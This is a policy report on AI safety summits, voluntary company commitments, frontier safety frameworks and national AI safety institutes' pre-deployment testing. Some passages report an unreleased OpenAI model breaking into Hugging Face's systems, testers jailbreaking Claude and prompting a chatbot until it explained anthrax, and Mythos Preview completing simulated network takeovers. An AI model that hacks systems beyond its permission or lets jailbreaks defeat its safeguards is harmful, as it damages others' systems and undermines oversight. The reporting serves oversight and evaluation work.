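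The remaining three topics were less about controlling developers. Participants debated whether the dangers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, outweigh their benefits for innovation and transparency. They also discussed interference in elections and how to spread the benefits of AI more widely. The summary mostly doesn't identify who argued for what, so it is impossible to tell who supported the idea of presuming models dangerous, or how many did.

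### The critics and the organisers' replies

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. The signatories included Amnesty International, the British Trades Union Congress and the main American union federation. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the organisers had focused on speculation about remote "existential risks" while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans.

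Sunak responded that he did not want to be alarmist and that nobody needed to lose sleep over losing control of AI, but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. In the summary, the UK government added that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present harms, and that participants wanted both tackled with the same energy. The agreements at Bletchley do not reflect this, since the testing understanding and the scientific report were both about frontier AI, while present harms such as unfair loan rejections got a sentence affirming fairness. The summary also contains a better reply, that other forums were already working on these harms. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. One summit didn't have to do everything, and the letter's description of the risks as remote does not fit cyberattacks and disinformation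 well.

The critics were mostly right about representation. Clifford's point about the venue explains why few people came, but not why the guest list included 40 industry organisations and no trade unions. The organisers had consulted more widely at events beforehand, with the Royal Society and others. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare argued that these events could not replace the expertise of unions and human rights groups. The exclusion was not total, since Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and were on the guest list.

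Other critics thought the agreements were too weak. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* cites a speaker who was still asking for a network of AI safety institutes after the governments had signed the declaration. This is weak evidence, because people who get one agreement usually ask for another, and governments did set up such a network a year later. The table of verbs above is stronger evidence. Sunak answered that understanding had to come before law. That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules on what a model may do, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to let governments test their models, since testing is how a government would gain that understanding.

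Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the event a success for the prime minister, mainly because of who came, including US Vice President Kamala Harris and the president of the European Commission. Sunak also obtained an agreement with both American and Chinese support, which many people had thought impossible. The text contained no obligations, and it is doubtful that he could have included them and kept both countries' support.

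### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept safety among its main topics, but the series then changed direction. France called its meeting of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gives priority to access for poorer countries, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. Its signatories also discussed energy use, for the first time at these summits.

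The Paris AI Action Summit statement builds very little on Bletchley and Seoul, although *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes it as building on both. The signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or testing before release. Of the eight policies that participants at Bletchley had agreed to revisit, the Paris statement takes up wider access to the benefits of AI and touches on open models, but it omits proving safety before deployment and testing during training.

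Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the third declaration in the series, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. American officials were by then warning against excessive regulation. The British government, which had started the series, objected that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security.

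India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was broader still. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists "secure and trusted AI" as one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside economic growth, science, skills, social empowerment, shared AI resources and efficient systems. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. The initial count of endorsements was 88 countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave 91.

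The United States and Britain probably returned in large part because the text requires so little. It is voluntary and stresses respect for national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the week brought strong investment but few binding commitments, which disappointed some who had hoped that middle powers would gain more influence over AI. By this time, the technical work that began at Bletchley was continuing mainly in the scientific report and the AI safety institutes rather than in the summit declarations.

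Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Geneva's two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. This gives safety a larger share of the stated agenda than it had in New Delhi. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of both priorities.

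## The Seoul summit and the companies' safety commitments

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second AI summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The governments mostly promised to cooperate, as they had at Bletchley. The companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks by a fixed date and to hold back models whose risks they could not control.

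### What the governments promised

The leaders came from the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley. Their declaration, which appears with the other government texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Safety had dominated the agenda six months earlier but was now one of three goals. The leaders supported the new AI safety institutes and annexed a Statement of Intent on cooperation between the institutes. They "welcome[d]" the revised OECD principles but only "note[d]" the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

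The ministers' group was larger. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks in their own countries to manage the risks of frontier AI, and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks.

The countries also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release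 a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe.

Shared thresholds would have been valuable because companies can otherwise set different limits on what is too dangerous to release. One developer might decide that a model is too dangerous if it helps a biology graduate make a pathogen, while a rival might worry only about help for complete novices. The rival could then release a model that the first developer would withhold, and both would have fully kept their promises.

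Governments never agreed on common thresholds, and the Paris statement of February 2025 contains none. In September 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the UN asking member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

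The UK government said China took part in the ministerial discussions in person, but MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China was not part of the agreements. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did sign the company commitments.

### What the companies had promised before

The forerunner of the company commitments was the set of voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September. They made eight promises:

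- test their models with internal and external red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect model weights from thieves
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- use AI on major global problems

The Seoul signatories repeated all eight White House commitments almost word for word, as a list of best practices they would follow. Those commitments required a company to test its model but allowed it to release the model whatever the result. At Seoul, the companies also agreed to tie release decisions to test results.

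The companies also came from more countries. The AGORA copy of the text lists Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada, alongside the large American developers.

### The eight commitments

The Seoul text groups the commitments under three outcomes. The first five commitments fall under Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks.

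In Commitment I, the companies commit to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of tests by outsiders.

Under Commitment II, companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. They should also take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments where appropriate. The thresholds should align with international agreements that those governments have joined, but governments never agreed on thresholds, so companies have had little to align with.

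Under Commitment III, companies state how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by securing its weights.

Under Commitment IV, a company must have a process for handling a model that reaches a threshold. It may develop and deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all. For example, a developer might find that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and add a filter that blocks such requests. If red-teamers keep getting past the filter, the developer should hold the model back, but the developer itself decides whether they have succeeded often enough to matter.

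Commitment V is to keep investing in better ways of doing all this.

Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only Commitment VI. Each company promises to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments, and to continuously review its internal governance. The companies did not promise to be accountable to any outside party.

Outcome 3 covers transparency. Under Commitment VII, companies agree to publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Under Commitment VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance. A company could satisfy the literal wording of Commitment VIII by announcing that no outsider takes part.

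### Who published a framework, and how good the frameworks were

The companies had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around that time, includes frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

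Ten frameworks from 16 companies is a decent result for a promise without penalties, but not all ten resulted from the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it took place. Among the companies that joined the commitments later, the American start-up Magic had a framework by then and the chipmaker Nvidia followed soon afterwards, while METR still listed the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax as having none.

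That made twelve frameworks, the number the 2025 grading study assessed. The graders used demanding criteria from risk management in established safety-critical industries, so a company could score as low as the median of about 18% without breaking any promise it made at Seoul. Under the Seoul text, however, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The graders found many of the commitments vague, so at least some of the frameworks probably fall short of this.

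### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to halt work on a model that could cross certain risk thresholds if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the commitment to pause no longer applies if Anthropic believes it is not ahead of its competitors. Anthropic blamed the change on the speed of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation.

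Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads their opening paragraph. The companies wrote that their approaches might change, "given the evolving state of the science", and promised to explain any change publicly. Anthropic did explain its change, but its main reasons were competition and the lack of regulation, not developments in the science. Commitment IV also contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. On the most natural reading, Anthropic no longer makes the commitment it made at Seoul.

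Anthropic introduced two kinds of document in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for its safeguards, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the overall danger from its models. The company still does most of what the Seoul text asks, judging by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and by Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) from August and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

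| Seoul commitment | Anthropic in late 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Publishes regular Risk Reports and reviews models before using them internally | Yes |
| II. Set thresholds | Has thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but changed both between one Risk Report and the next | Partly |
| III. State safeguards | Applies its stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, across its models | Yes |
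| IV. Hold back a model if its risks stay too high | Makes no such promise if a competitor has released a comparable model | No |
| V. Keep improving | Built an automated system that looks for ways past its filters on biological weapons, ahead of a January 2027 target | Yes |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Gives its chief executive and board, among others, a veto over big advances in capability | Yes, on paper |
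| VII. Be transparent | Publishes its policy, Roadmap and Risk Reports, under its own rules on redaction | Yes |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Says that outside experts will review its Risk Reports | Yes, though this asks for little |

The "yes" entries describe Anthropic's current practices, which may not last. Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. He also says the provision for outside review is weaker than it looks, since Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice" of comprehensive public review.

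Anthropic has kept revising its approach. In a Roadmap of 19 October 2026, it suggested that rules on releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy on this. A month later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy shortly before its stock market listing.

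### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 seems, at first, more encouraging for supporters of frameworks. The company had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many research projects involving Astra until they met a tougher security standard.

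OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it later that month with stronger safeguards, including new monitoring. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

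This is better evidence for thresholds than anything in the frameworks themselves, because a developer reached one and made real sacrifices. It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, since the Hugging Face breach had embarrassed OpenAI and might have led to a pause anyway. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework just as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. A revision was reasonable because much of the framework dated from 2023, but a developer that rewrites its limits when it reaches them has an obvious temptation to loosen them.

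Accounts also differ on who inside OpenAI does this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Under Commitment VII, companies should be open about how they assign such responsibilities, so outsiders should be able to tell which account is correct.

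### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Two further voluntary texts followed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that reflects that summer's events, to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

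The accord's commitment to an outside auditor is firmer than anything comparable at Seoul, where the companies promised only to consider outside results as appropriate. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common testing method. A company could therefore comply in full by hiring a friendly auditor and agreeing on an easy test. The four layers also include no thresholds and no duty to hold back a dangerous model. In this respect the accord was a step back, because all six companies had already accepted both at Seoul or when they joined the commitments later.

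Trump described the accord as "morally binding", although it carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, after a meeting that President Macron convened. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists as its first signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. The fullest account of the promises is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government communiqué. Developers agreed to disclose the known risks of their systems,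 let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments planned secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

The French presidency claimed that the Call was the first text to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul summit, where 16 companies from several continents signed the same commitments. The Call was new in that companies and governments made promises in one text and agreed to put the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository in a standard format. This could let readers easily compare developers, which they cannot do under the G7's reporting scheme.

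| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 companies | US president and 6 companies | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | A common framework for evaluating risk, still to be written |
| Holding back a model | Yes, if risks stay above the threshold | No | Means of shutting a model down |
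| Outside checks | Considered "as appropriate" | An external auditor or evaluator | Qualified independent experts |
| Publication | Safety frameworks | Not among the four layers | Non-sensitive test results |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

The Call's main weakness is its missing signatories. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says that he has nothing against the content but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

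Macron has suggested a way to enforce the Call. According to dpa-AFX, he told a summit in Barbados later that month that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in a market. If the signatory countries did this, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to sign. But the countries would need a law to impose this condition, and the Call would effectively no longer be voluntary.

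### Whether voluntary commitments survive competition

Voluntary commitments have some advantages. Companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the Gulf signed the same text on a single day, and no legislature has authority over all of them. Good practices can also spread. In its review of the Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz recounts it, Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and notes that legislators in California and New York then wrote the idea into law. It also says the policy led it to build modestly stronger safeguards. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the sequence of events fits its account.

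The argument against relying on these commitments is that companies keep only the promises that are easy to keep. Publishing a framework is easy, and most of the Seoul signatories did it. Giving a government early access to a model is harder. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done so. Holding back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do this.

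Anthropic's argument for withdrawing the commitment is that if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, a pause by one careful company does little to protect anyone and leaves the field to developers who care less about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside the company, maintains that it was a mistake to make such specific commitments at all and that ambitious goals work better.

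But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the limit for them all. Anthropic itself also decides whether a rival's model is comparable, and it has a strong financial interest in finding that it is comparable. Mowshowitz adds that other people relied on the old promise when making decisions, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He thanks Anthropic, however, for announcing the change in advance.

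The Seoul pledge could not assure a company that paused development that its rivals would do the same. A joint pledge should in principle provide that assurance, because every company gives up the same freedom, but at Seoul each company set its own thresholds and nobody had the power to check whether it respected them. Common thresholds would have helped, but governments failed to produce them. At the time, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, called international agreement on red lines vital, and Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would need to be backed by regulation.

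Anthropic implicitly concedes some of this in its new policy, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz, citing the forecaster Peter Wildeford, argues that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. This is a fair test because a company in the lead cannot say that a competitor forced it to fall short.

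## The national AI safety institutes

To check a company's claims about a frontier model, a government needs access to the model and people who know how to test it. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. The institutes have been fairly successful at recruiting these people, especially in Britain. They still depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and in 2026 the British institute found that it also depended on the US government.

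### What the first three institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three have technical staff but no power to regulate, and they concentrate on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments.

Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the institutes' lack of power. A small body that doesn't issue fines or distribute welfare payments needs less procedure, so it can move quickly, and it attracts less political opposition. It also has some leverage because it is part of the government, but only while companies think that refusing to cooperate might lead to a law.

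The institutes work on research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations are central to all three. In research, the British institute has developed tests and studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In standards, the American institute published draft guidance in July 2024 on preventing misuse of powerful models, including how to define risk thresholds and protect a model from theft. The institutes cooperate by sharing methods and findings with companies, academics and other governments.

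Japan's institute, part of an agency under the economy ministry, has a more modest role. It studies evaluation methods, and has matched Japan's AI guidelines for business to the American risk management framework so that companies can see where the two overlap. It announced that it would not do research and development and planned to draw on other institutes' work. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicating British and American tests, but it makes Japan dependent on their quality.

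### How Britain and the United States built theirs

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November. The institute is directly within the science and technology department. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had also publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

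The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave the Commerce Department several AI tasks, including a plan to promote technical standards abroad. The department placed the institute in one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was a good fit because it had published its own framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and companies were used to working with it on voluntary standards. But the institute had only about a dozen staff in 2024, and it was easy to change because Congress had not written it into law. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the institute's future was then largely up to his administration.

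The American and British institutes both recruited well-known researchers. Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute, had pioneered training models on human feedback. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British one, had worked on supervising AI systems through debate.

### Similar bodies elsewhere

Other governments set up bodies that resembled these institutes to varying degrees. Most of the details below come from Araujo and colleagues (October 2024).

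| Body | Mandate | Budget and staff in 2024 | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030; more than 30 technical researchers | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024–25; about a dozen staff | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods, standards | Unclear | None |
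| EU AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set it up | Enforces EU law |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set it up in 2022 | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million | None |
| French AI Evaluation Centre | Research, innovation, evaluations | Unclear | None |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research | Opened in November 2024, after the comparison | None |

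The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that is also a regulator. It has an AI safety unit and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, but it also oversees the rules for the EU's whole AI market. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre. France put more weight on innovation than the others did.

The budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Britain's £100 million, spread evenly to 2030, is roughly £15 million a year, which is more than the American institute had, but less than ten times as much.

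### How a pre-deployment test works

The US and UK institutes' best-documented early collaboration was their test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing of a model before release. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way that autumn.

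A test starts with an agreement under which the developer gives the testers access to a finished or nearly finished model for a limited period. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered research, testing and evaluation. The British institute had voluntary arrangements and had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June.

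The institutes then choose which risks to examine. For Claude they chose biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For o1 they left out the safeguards. The version OpenAI gave them lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have been of limited use anyway.

Most of the testing is automatic. In some tests the model answers questions, and another model grades the answers. In others it works as an agent. The testers' software sends it a description of the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command. The software runs the command on an isolated computer, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next command. This continues until the model finishes the task or runs out of attempts. In the American hacking tests of o1, for example, the model had to find a hidden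 piece of text using no more than 100 messages, and it had ten tries at each challenge.

A badly written prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. The US and UK institutes therefore ran their tests on a practice set first, looked for problems and adjusted the prompts before running the full set, according to their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to repair their software and run everything again.

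Experts do the testing that is hard to automate, watching the model attempt a task and judging what it could do in practice. For o1, the American institute brought in hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and biologists from the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A private testing company would struggle to get such help from government agencies.

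Other experts try to break the safeguards. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, described the British red team testing a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

Finally, the institutes report to the developer and publish some of what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI both received initial findings before release, which in principle gave them time to act. The institutes did not publish their results until four weeks after Anthropic released Claude and 13 days after OpenAI released o1, and the British institute did not publish its biology results for either model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions that the institutes tested the model but leaves out what they found.

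### What the 2024 tests found

The institutes compared each new model with similar ones already available to see whether it added much. The table gives the main scores for hacking and software, with the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking challenges at apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
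| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are too small to mean anything. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) on the American hacking test, and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for scores in this range. The result for o1 is a bit more informative, since it solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more in cryptography.

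The published numbers also contain what looks like a mistake. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the model 46% on the British apprentice-level test, level with its best rival. NIST's summary of the same test gives o1 only 36%. Claude scored 36% a month earlier, so someone may have copied that figure across. At 46% o1 looks equal to its rival, but at 36% it looks clearly worse.

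The American institute tested Claude on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. But with access to software for analysing DNA and proteins, it beat the experts on questions about interpreting genetic sequences. Testing the model alone would not have shown this, and a user with bad intentions would presumably have the software too.

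The most worrying finding was about safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases by using public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). The British testers found they could do so routinely. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and neither institute had the power to ask for a delay.

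The institutes did not claim such a power would have been useful to them. They warned against treating the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate to release. They had limited time, spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and expected users to find better techniques later. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the models could do, which makes a pre-deployment test better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

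### The 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

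The tests were much harder than in 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

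This is stronger evidence of danger than anything in the 2024 reports, since a model that can finish the whole sequence needs much less help from a skilled attacker. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

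Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulation based on industrial equipment. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. If the institute had tested only the April version, its results would have been out of date within weeks, which is a good argument for continuing to test models after the first announcement.

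### New names and current budgets

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In Britain the change of name seems to have made little difference to the tests. The institute still works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of people, and it had tested for hacking and biological risks from the start. But the new name makes it harder to argue that the institute should also look at unfair treatment of job applicants.

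The US institute's change of name fits a broader shift. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 NIST also removed the word "safety" from the name of the consortium of more than 280 organisations that it had set up around the institute. The consortium's aims now include innovation and wider use of American AI, but it has kept a group on chemical and biological security.

The British institute now has about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, in which case the annual gap is smaller than it appears. The American budget has hardly grown since 2024, although most of the leading developers are American. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down far higher pay from AI companies.

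### Access before 2026

Journalists reported early on that developers were slow to give Britain's institute access to unreleased models, but the institute denied this, as Araujo and colleagues note. The reports are hard to verify because neither the access arrangements nor the requests were public. By late 2024, the two institutes were clearly getting some models before release.

By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers deeper access, including models at several stages of development, configurations that the public could not use and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Such access is probably the best argument for the voluntary approach, since companies are more likely to show unfinished work to a partner than to an inspector who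 might fine them. However, the Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained.

### Washington and the British institute

In 2026 the US government began to decide who could see the most powerful American models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an early June executive order that provided for a voluntary preview for the US government before any other partner. The threshold for including a model was classified. On 12 June the administration barred all non-US nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

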